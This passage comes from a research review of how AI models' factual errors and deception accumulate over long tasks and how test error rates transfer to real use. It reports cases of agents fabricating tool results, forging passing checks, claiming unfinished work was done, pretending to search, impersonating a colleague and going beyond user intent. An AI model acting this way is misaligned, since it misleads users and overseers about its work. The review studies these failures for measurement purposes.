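A reminder of the correct count before every message fixed the planted error within two steps in all 20 runs. An ordinary program could keep such a value and supply it to the model. But when Serval repeated the rules of the task before each record, every run still had an error in recognising duplicates within 25 steps.

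Recognising duplicates was the only part of the task that got worse over time without any interference. The model had to flag codes it had already seen. It wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes in the first half of the runs and 39 of 3,740 in the second half. A wrong flag is a false statement about the supplied text, so this is direct evidence that such statements can become more common as a run goes on. But the evidence comes from one small model compressed to 4 bits, and Serval can't separate the effect of time from that of a longer context or a longer list of codes to remember.

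Models also copy wrong answers that they appear to have given before. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, asked a model a question, inserted a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and asked the same question again without telling the model that the answer was wrong. In some tests they repeated this up to ten times.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% of their accuracy on 43 problems about shapes when given such a history. The drop on coding problems was 36% after five planted mistakes, but that test used only problems that each model had failed on its first try, so it can't show how often a planted mistake would make a model fail a problem it normally solves.

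Nam and colleagues' tests of seven small open models are more useful in this respect because they picked the planted answer at random from the wrong options, so it wasn't necessarily a mistake the model would have made. On hard science questions with four options, the planted answer made up 65% to 94% of the models' wrong answers after five repetitions, compared with about a third if it had no influence. On a sample of these questions, a model's original accuracy on a question was a poor predictor of whether it would resist the planted answer, so models can be swayed even on facts they reliably get right.

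Three of the small models answered questions from six exams with one to five planted mistakes. Their accuracy, averaged over the exams, fell by 10% to 42% after one mistake and by 24% to 62% after five. Some of these exams test scientific knowledge, so many of the errors are false statements about the world, unlike in most research on long tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the shape problems in this study even though it had a thinking mode, whereas thinking protected the Qwen3 models from wrong sums. This may be because the earlier turns in Sinha's study contained answers to other questions, which a model can ignore, while those in Nam's contained an answer to the same question. An agent that returns to a question it has already answered is in the same situation as the models in Nam's study, so starting a new session may help it more than asking it to think again.

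Nam and colleagues also trained small models on histories with planted errors. This made the models much better at ignoring such errors, but it didn't reliably help them correct their own wrong answers over several attempts.

### Documents after 20 edits

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested a more realistic kind of long task in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They had 19 models repeatedly edit real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy, music notation and recipes.

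Laban and colleagues used edits that can be undone, so nobody had to write a correct version of each edited document to compare with the model's. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. Ten such round trips make 20 edits.

After each round trip, a program written for that domain compares the result with the original. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients (40% of the score), the steps (40%) and the tips (20%). Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't. The standard test used documents of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and added 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model didn't need.

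The table shows average scores for six of the models. The fourth column shows what the score would be if every round trip removed the same share of the content as the first. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at a constant rate of loss | Runs with a large loss |
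| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 0 | 96% |

The top three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a short test can miss a large difference between models.

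The losses slowed as the edits continued. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in its first round trip and 0.6 in its last. When Laban and colleagues continued to 100 edits, the model's score fell to 58.7, with most of the loss in the first half. The losses probably slowed partly because the damage was uneven. Large losses in a few round trips accounted for 80% or more of the total, and many documents had no large losses. The documents most prone to damage lose much of their content early, while the rest keep theirs. The list of edits also repeated after five to ten round trips, so later edits were less likely to expose a new weakness.

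The average of 25% therefore doesn't describe a typical document. A user would more often see several perfect edits and then one that ruins a section. This may be worse than steady small losses, because the perfect edits lead the user to trust the agent.

Results varied just as much between domains. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python programming was the only domain where most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 domains.

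They also varied the conditions. These are the results for GPT 5.4.

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without the unneeded files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools for reading and writing files and running code | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

The unneeded files barely affected scores after one round trip but lowered them by 6 points after ten. Laban and colleagues describe the effects of document size and number of edits as multiplying each other, but their figures suggest a milder interaction. Each extra 1,000 tokens of document length lowered scores by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. If every round trip had added the same loss, the total after ten would have been 7 points.

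All four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools lost more content than they did without them, by an average of 6 points. This is surprising, since a program can change one line of a file without touching the others. But the models mostly used the tools to rewrite whole files, and they read two to five times as much text. GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and lost only 3 more points with tools, while GPT 4.1 used code for 10% and lost 9 more.

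Each edit in this experiment took place in a new session, so the model never saw its earlier replies, and errors could carry over only through the document. The results therefore aren't evidence of self-conditioning. The score also combines false statements with failed work, since it counts both a changed amount in a ledger, which misstates the organisation's spending, and a missing entry, which is an omission. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly corrupted it, which is more dangerous because nothing looks missing.

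The scores may even overstate how well the models did, because a partial change is easier to undo than a complete one. In about a sixth of the edits that Laban and colleagues checked, the model had carried out only part of the instruction.

Microsoft's follow-up to its paper, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test. It says the benchmark doesn't measure task completion or user satisfaction, and that its simple set of tools doesn't represent products built for particular work. The note reports a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models over 20 edits, and less than 1% for Python. It also says current products can reduce the damage with checks, specialised tools and human oversight.

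The experiment does have those limits, since nobody converts a ledger back and forth ten times without looking at it, and a person who reviewed each edit would catch some of the large losses. But the note doesn't measure how much the checks in actual products help, so its reassurance is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The newest models in the paper date from around March 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Those two models may well do much better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months. But a Snorkel AI leaderboard, which tests how code gets worse as agents keep adding to it, suggests that long projects still cause trouble. It has 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra passed 16% of the checkpoints on the strictest measure and 69% on the most lenient. These results measure failures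 in code, though, and don't measure how often the model made a false claim.

### When errors make the run longer

Errors make runs longer, so finding more errors in long runs doesn't show that length causes errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a November 2026 study of failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

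In one reported run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited 81 turns for a reply, in a run of 98 actions. A chart of success against number of steps would show this as a long, failed run, although the decisive mistakes came before the waiting began.

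The same problem affects comparisons between models. On *ITBench-AA*, a test of IT work, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while the much smaller Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 turns and scored 37%. Gemini may have taken more turns because it was stuck, so these results don't show that it would have done better if someone had stopped it earlier.

One solution is to measure the length of the task instead of the length of the run. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need to complete it. Buying headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight actions, however many attempts an agent needs. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps and found that performance fell as the horizon grew. This removes the confound, but the added steps can make a task more complicated,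 so the decline may not be due to length alone.

Sinha, Serval and Laban all fixed the number of steps beforehand, so their results don't have this problem, but Rahman's do. Rahman and colleagues found that 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run were new, compared with 39% in the last third. The rest followed from earlier mistakes. That fits a build-up of errors, but agents that have gone badly wrong also tend to keep going longer, which adds more of these follow-on mistakes.

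Working for longer can improve an agent's results. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), five models worked for 12 hours on 134 tasks in which they could learn from the environment's responses, and their average scores kept rising. The curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.8's results rises from about 30% after one hour to 51% after 12. The scores measure how well the work turned out, so an agent could make many false statements along the way and still improve.

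### False claims inside failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues come closest to tracing how a false statement spreads through an agent's work. They examined 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering research questions, and looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure. That fault was a fabrication in 25 runs (26%), such as the result of a search that no agent had made. A failed tool can lead to such a fabrication, as the previous section showed. Bad decisions were a more common first fault, at 42%.

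The faults came early, typically 18% of the way through a run, and the agents usually had a chance to correct them. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent whose job was to check the work noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one, and no response completely removed the error.

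These figures don't measure how often agents fabricate, because the study covered only failures. A fabrication that did no harm, or that the agent corrected in time, would not appear. The classifications are also uncertain because a Claude model made them and no person has checked a sample. In the runs where a person had earlier labeled the first fault, the model's label was within one step of the human one 59% of the time, though the two labels were defined slightly differently.

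Runs that seem to have succeeded can also contain false claims. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test, and some of these runs were counted as solved. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct by itself, so a user who read only the end would often see no sign of trouble. That figure isn't the share of runs that ended with a false claim, because a final step can also be correct when the agent honestly reports that it failed.

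## Do error rates measured in tests match those in real use?

Error rates measured in tests are usually higher or lower than those in real use. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 Thinking without web search, 1% to 4% of its claims were wrong on long-form prompts, and it answered 40% of short trivia questions wrongly. In ChatGPT conversations with search, 4.5% of its claims were wrong. Tests are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating their error rates in use, but the comparisons are sometimes wrong too, even between two versions of the same model.

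### Rates, rankings and changes

Transfer is the degree to which a test result holds in real use. Suppose a test finds error rates of 2% for model A and 4% for model B, and the rates in use are 6% and 9%. The absolute rates don't transfer, but the ranking does. If an update then lowers model A's error rate both in the test and in use, the direction of change also transfers, even if the improvement is much smaller in use.

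A hospital deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough needs to know its absolute error rate. A company choosing between two models can manage with knowing which one makes fewer errors, and a developer checking an update mainly needs to know whether the error rate rose or fell.

The error rate in use is a weighted average:

E = w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + ... + w_n e_n

A model's error rate in real use is the average of its error rates on each type of request under the conditions of use, weighted by each type's share of requests. A test made up of hard questions misrepresents those shares, and one that turns off a search tool that users have gives the wrong error rates. If one model has a lower error rate than the others on every type of request, it ranks first whatever the shares are. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on what people ask.

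### GPT-5 in tests and in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for the same models on public test prompts and on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The public prompts came from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. In one version of the public test, the models answered without search. On the ChatGPT prompts, they answered with search on.

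The table shows the share of claims that were wrong, assuming the bars in OpenAI's chart of the public prompts follow the order of its legend. GPT-5 main is the faster model, which answers without extended reasoning.

| Model | LongFact concepts, no search | LongFact objects, no search | FActScore, no search | ChatGPT traffic, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
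| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5 main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 12.9% |

The test ranking of o3 and GPT-4o didn't hold in real use. On the public prompts, o3's error rate was four to seven times GPT-4o's, but in traffic their rates were level. o3's three test rates happen to average 12.7%, the same as its rate in traffic, while GPT-4o's average 2.5%, about a fifth of its rate in traffic. No single correction factor would therefore convert these test results into rates in real use.

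GPT-5 Thinking's error rate was 81% to 85% lower than o3's on the public prompts and 65% lower in user traffic, so the improvement carried over to real use but was smaller. GPT-5 main did slightly worse than GPT-4o on two of the three public sets but made 26% fewer errors in traffic.

### Search, prompts and graders

These results can't show what caused the gap, because the two settings differed in at least three ways. The prompts were different, the models had search in only one setting, and OpenAI graded the answers differently.

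Weights & Biases, which makes tools for developing models, lists lower error rates on the public prompts, apparently from OpenAI's runs with search on. GPT-5 Thinking got 0.7% to 1.0% of claims wrong, and o3 got 4.5% to 5.7% wrong. Search removed about three quarters of both models' errors on biographies. But even with search on in both settings, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate on real traffic was at least four times its rate on the public prompts, and o3's was more than twice its rate on them.

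Compared with the test, search therefore lowered the error rate in ChatGPT, but something about the real conversations, or the way OpenAI graded them, raised it by more for most of these models. The prompts are a likely cause, since the web has plenty of accurate text about notable people and broad concepts, but less about many of the things people ask a chatbot.

The graders add some uncertainty. On the public prompts, o3 listed the claims in each answer and checked them with search. It may have missed some of its own mistakes, but that would have lowered its measured error rate, which was still high. On real user traffic, another model with web access graded the answers, and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI found that the grader tended to be right about errors the reviewers had missed.

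Even a small bias in a grader matters when errors are rare. If the grader wrongly flagged 2% of true claims, those false alarms would make up about two fifths of GPT-5 Thinking's measured error rate of 4.5%, but only about a seventh of o3's 12.7%.

Measurements on traffic also differ from each other. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 four months later, again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine's summary, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims contained errors, compared with 4.5% in August. But 7.3% of its responses had a major error, up from 4.8%. OpenAI may have used a newer version of the model, different conversations or a different way of counting claims. Since the two figures moved in opposite directions, the grader probably found a different number of claims per response.

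The same release shows the effect of search more clearly. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats figures from Mashable for the same three models, apparently measured without search. The table puts them next to Aigazine's figures, assuming that both count responses with a major error and that Aigazine's were measured with search on.

| Model | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% |
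| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 did best both with and without search, but GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5.1 without search and better with it. If the assumption is right, adding search was enough to reverse the ranking of those two versions. This is tentative because the figures are secondhand.

### Tests that got worse while traffic got better

GPT-5.2 is also the clearest case where a change measured in tests did not go in the same direction in real use. OpenAI measured how often the model was deceptive, meaning that its answer misrepresented its reasoning or actions. This category is broader than factual error because it includes overconfidence as well as invented facts or citations and false reports of what tools returned.

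| Setting | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Question about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Question about a missing image, looser format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Search tool that returns errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

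Deception in real use fell by about four fifths, while results on three of the tests got much worse. OpenAI traced part of the worse result on the missing-image test to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left the model no permitted way to report that there was no image. GPT-5.2 followed the format more strictly, so it made up more numbers.

Few ChatGPT users ask about an image, forget to attach it and ask for only an integer in reply. If one request in 10,000 were like that, the rise from 34.3% to 88.8% would add only about 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate. But if a company's software sends photographs of meters to a model and accepts only a number, it makes this kind of request whenever an upload fails. For that company, the test would be a better guide than the overall rate in ChatGPT traffic.

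OpenAI compared a test with live use in two other cases, though neither measured factual errors. In one, GPT-5 main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and in live trials sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This close match is weaker evidence that tests predict real use than it would otherwise be, because OpenAI had trained the model to score well on conversations that resembled its traffic.

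In the other comparison, test results did not match those in real use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, the share of safe responses in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, but the company saw no increase in undesirable responses in live experiments. Bad responses on such a topic may be too rare in ordinary traffic for an experiment to detect a change. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which the next section covers.

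### How tests can overstate errors

Many tests use questions that models are likely to get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 Thinking on SimpleQA's short questions without search, the model got 40% of them wrong, nine times the share of claims it got wrong in real use. One figure counts answers and the other counts claims, but the gap is so wide mainly because SimpleQA's questions are obscure and the model couldn't search.

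Tests that use real users' prompts can also overrepresent difficult ones. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 prompts on 150 topics from people's conversations with language models. The prompts were chosen because they often led to factual errors, so an average over them would overstate how often users see an error. *FactBench* sorts them into easy, moderate and hard prompts. Models were less accurate on the harder ones, and Llama 3.1 405B did no better than the 70B version.

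OpenAI's more recent tests are also deliberately hard. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. As with GPT-6 Astra's test, the resulting error rates don't apply to ordinary use, but they are more useful for judging whether errors are rising or falling. On the same sets, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. The improvement was similar on all three, which is decent evidence that users would see fewer errors too, although none of the sets includes easy requests.

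The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but only by about 30% on the other two sets. The benefit of switching to Luna would therefore depend on what a user asked.

Users who rely on a whole response may also benefit little from a newer model's more accurate claims if it makes more of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on flagged conversations, the model's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's. Its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it tended to make more claims in each one. If the first figure means 23% fewer wrong claims, about a quarter more claims per response would explain the difference.

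### The mix of requests

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) shows how much an error rate can depend on the requests in a test. The study gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some named a software package that doesn't exist, and others asked for an algorithm that is mathematically impossible. In 54% of responses, the models wrote the code anyway, which the study counts as a hallucination even with a warning.

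Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%. The rest came from particular models failing on particular requests, and from chance. Because there were only 17 responses to each request, chance inflates the 34% by about three points, but even after correcting for this, the request mattered about twice as much as the model.

Models invented code for 94% of requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript package, but for only 14% of those that misspelled the name of a real one. If nine in ten faulty requests were misspellings and the rest named nonexistent JavaScript packages, the error rate on faulty requests would be 22%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 86%. That 64-point difference is almost as large as the gap between the best model in the study (23%) and the worst (90%).

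Wording also affected how often models fabricated. They did so in 64% of cases when asked for an example for internal documentation, and in about 44% when the request sounded like a curious person's question. A test written as questions could therefore understate the errors of a tool that mostly receives instructions.

The 34% share depends on the mix of requests in the benchmark. The benchmark deliberately combines requests that nearly every model gets wrong with requests that none gets wrong, so the share would be lower among more similar requests. But requests in real use also vary widely.

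Dasu and colleagues also gave the models 91 requests that could be fulfilled, and the hallucination rate was 5%. If one request in 50 were impossible, the overall rate would be about 6%, far below the headline figure of 54%. The ranking of the models carried over somewhat better. Models that hallucinated more on impossible requests also tended to hallucinate more on ordinary ones, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match.

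One exception was MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate on impossible requests but a rate of 9% on ordinary ones, higher than most of the larger models. This is partly because the study normally counts a response as a hallucination if the model uses up its output limit before answering, which MiniMax-M3 did on 8 of the 91 ordinary requests. Getting no answer would annoy a developer but wouldn't mislead them.

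### Assistants answering news questions

Audits of finished products avoid some of these problems because they include the search tool, the system prompt and everything else the company adds. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

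That figure includes sourcing problems as well as factual errors, so it is not a factual error rate. Sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading reference, were the most common and affected 31% of answers, while major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini ranked last, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, but this was mostly because of its sourcing, so the ranking doesn't show that it made the most false statements.

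Even 20% is far above the 4.8% rate of major errors that OpenAI found in GPT-5 Thinking's responses in traffic, though it is close to the 20.6% it reported for GPT-4o. The broadcasters chose the questions themselves and asked only about news, where facts change quickly and a search may return an outdated page. Because the audit covered only this one demanding type of request, it doesn't show how often an average user would read something false.

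### Medical advice in a conversation

A model can answer a question well and still fail to help a person who needs the answer. Bean and colleagues tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised study with 1,298 people in Britain. Each person read a description of a medical situation and had to name conditions that could explain it and decide what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

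When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

The study scored the conclusions people reached, not each statement a model made, so the 60-point drop doesn't measure a rise in the models' own error rate. Participants often left out important symptoms, which left the model answering a vaguer question than the one in the test. Sometimes a model mentioned the right condition and the person didn't pick it up. These models are old, and newer ones may ask for missing details more often. But the study gives a good reason not to treat a score on written medical cases as the accuracy of the advice patients end up with.

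### When users get a different model from the one tested

Error rates in real use can also differ from those in tests because of faults in the system that runs the model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three such faults, which overlapped in August and early September of that year and made Claude's answers worse.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised that to 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw none. The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters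 in the reply. The third caused the software that picks out the most probable tokens to sometimes drop the best one.

Anthropic's routine evaluations didn't pick up the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the final score. An average also hides a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests went to a faulty server and the error rate there rose from 5% to 25%, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 5.16%, much too small a change for an ordinary test to detect.

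Anthropic didn't publish a count of false statements, so we can't tell from this case how much less factually reliable Claude became. But the case does show that a score that is accurate for the model a company tested can be wrong for some users. Anthropic's remedies included making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

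## Can error rates in use be forecast before release?

Developers can roughly forecast how often a new model will misbehave in use. In OpenAI's tests, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though one was off by a factor of 21. These forecasts covered misbehaviours such as pretending to have searched the web, not factual errors in general.

### Adding up the conditions

The weighted average from the previous section also works for deployment conditions. A developer measures the error rate under each condition and weights it by the share of requests that will be made under it.

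| Condition | Share of requests | Error rate | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short prompt, working tools | 70% | 5% | 3.5 points |
| Long input | 25% | 8% | 2.0 points |
| Silent tool failure | 5% | 30% | 1.5 points |
| All requests | 100% | | 7.0% |

A simple test with short prompts and working tools would give an error rate of 5%, not 7%. The forecast also depends heavily on the share of requests in each condition, and operators seldom know how common silent failures are. If silent failures affected 10% of requests instead of 5%, and ordinary requests made up 65%, the overall error rate would be 8.25%.

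The table puts every request in one row, but a request can meet several conditions at once, and their effects don't always add. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% normally, 8% with a long input and 7% when compressed to 4 bits (these figures are also invented). Adding the two increases gives 10% for a compressed model with a long input. But Mekala and colleagues found that the damage from 4-bit compression tended to grow with input length, so the true rate might be 25%. If a fifth of requests met both conditions and the rest met neither, the developer would forecast an overall error rate of 6%, but the actual rate would be 9%.

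The only way to find the 25% is to test the two conditions together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a possible case from the company's own use of coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users had intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because the newer model is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings. The effect could be stronger when the system prompt also emphasises persistence. A test at low reasoning effort with a plain prompt might miss most of it.

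Testing every combination of conditions soon requires a large number of trials. Six conditions with only two settings each make 64 combinations, and each combination needs enough trials to measure its error rate.

### How many trials are enough?

A model that makes no mistakes on 300 questions could still be wrong about once in every 100. If a model makes an error with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without an error with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate that a perfect result still allows at 95% confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Running 300 trials for each of the 64 combinations would take 19,200 trials.

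*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a larger sample of 100,000 replies, in which a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes many more replies than detecting it. If a behaviour occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 100,000 will typically contain between 23 and 47 cases, so the estimated rate could easily be off by a third.

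Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. Eliav's models invented no answers in 5,760 responses to 120 questions about missing facts. This would put the rate of invented answers below about 0.05% if the responses were independent, but only below about 2.5% if a model always treats a given question the same way.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) describes a five-step test that uses real ChatGPT conversations. Using real conversations removes the need to list the deployment conditions.

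1. They picked user messages at random from conversations with a recent model, and kept each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model wrote the next reply, in a setup meant to resemble ChatGPT's.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the replies for each tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flagged became the forecast.
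5. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its real replies, and the researchers compared the two rates.

Because the sample is random, each condition and combination of conditions appears about as often as it does in use, so evaluators don't have to estimate how much weight to give each one.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out conversations with attached files, business accounts, coding agents and requests from outside developers' software. Long documents, operators' own system prompts and long agent runs are probably most common in the excluded conversations, so the forecasts cover few of the harder conditions in this report.

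The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation. The older model wrote all the earlier replies, so a forecast can't show how the new model's mistakes would build up. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns.

### Misbehaviours, not factual errors

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven were types of harmful content or conversation, such as hate and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception. One of these, "fabricated facts", covers only statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they aren't, so it excludes errors such as a wrong date that the model gives without any such sign.

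The grader flagged fabricated facts in about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies, while OpenAI had found major factual errors in 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses in real use. The models and graders differ, but the size of the gap suggests that fabricated facts are only a small part of what users would call factual errors.

The check after release is also limited because it compares the grader's flags before release with its flags afterwards. If the grader missed half of all fabrications in both settings, the forecast would look perfect even though the forecast and measured rates were both half the true rate.

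### How good were the forecasts?

A developer may mainly want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, which replays conversations, with OpenAI's usual test, which uses conversations selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them. Among categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual test did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

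All 13 cases were about harmful content, because the usual test doesn't cover deception. Three of the usual test's six misses were about extremist content, where it had found no bad replies from any model and so couldn't predict the direction of change. Without those three cases, the replayed conversations would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the usual test in 7 of 10, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. Across all the categories with large changes, including deception, the replayed conversations predicted the right direction 84% of the time.

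Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

Misbehaviour rates often change little between releases, so a developer could also forecast well by assuming that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, forecasts based on replayed conversations did not beat this assumption overall (p = 0.66). They scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse.

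Williams and colleagues point out that their method was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and a developer can't know beforehand which categories they will be. In the other nine, the method was more accurate in only three.

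The table shows the categories closest to factual reliability, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming unfinished work was done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
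| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Pretended searches | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replaying conversations predicted almost exactly how much false statements about tools would increase, which was threefold. But it also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, and the rate rose by a fifth. These two categories strongly affected the overall score because the scoring rule gives more weight to common misbehaviours. Overall, the method did worse than a forecast of no change. It would have done better than that forecast if fabricated facts were excluded, and much worse if the tool category were excluded.

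Not all of the forecasts were made before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) published early estimates in March, mainly as a check for large increases in misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers improved the simulation and finalised new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes, so nobody could have adjusted these forecasts to fit the results. The forecasts they had registered in March did no better against the assumption of no change (p = 0.64).

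The researchers also corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One was a typo that recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the forecast of no change look worse than it was. Disclosing these corrections makes the final figures more credible.

### The pretended searches

The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. A user who believes the model has searched may trust the answer more, although no source supports it.

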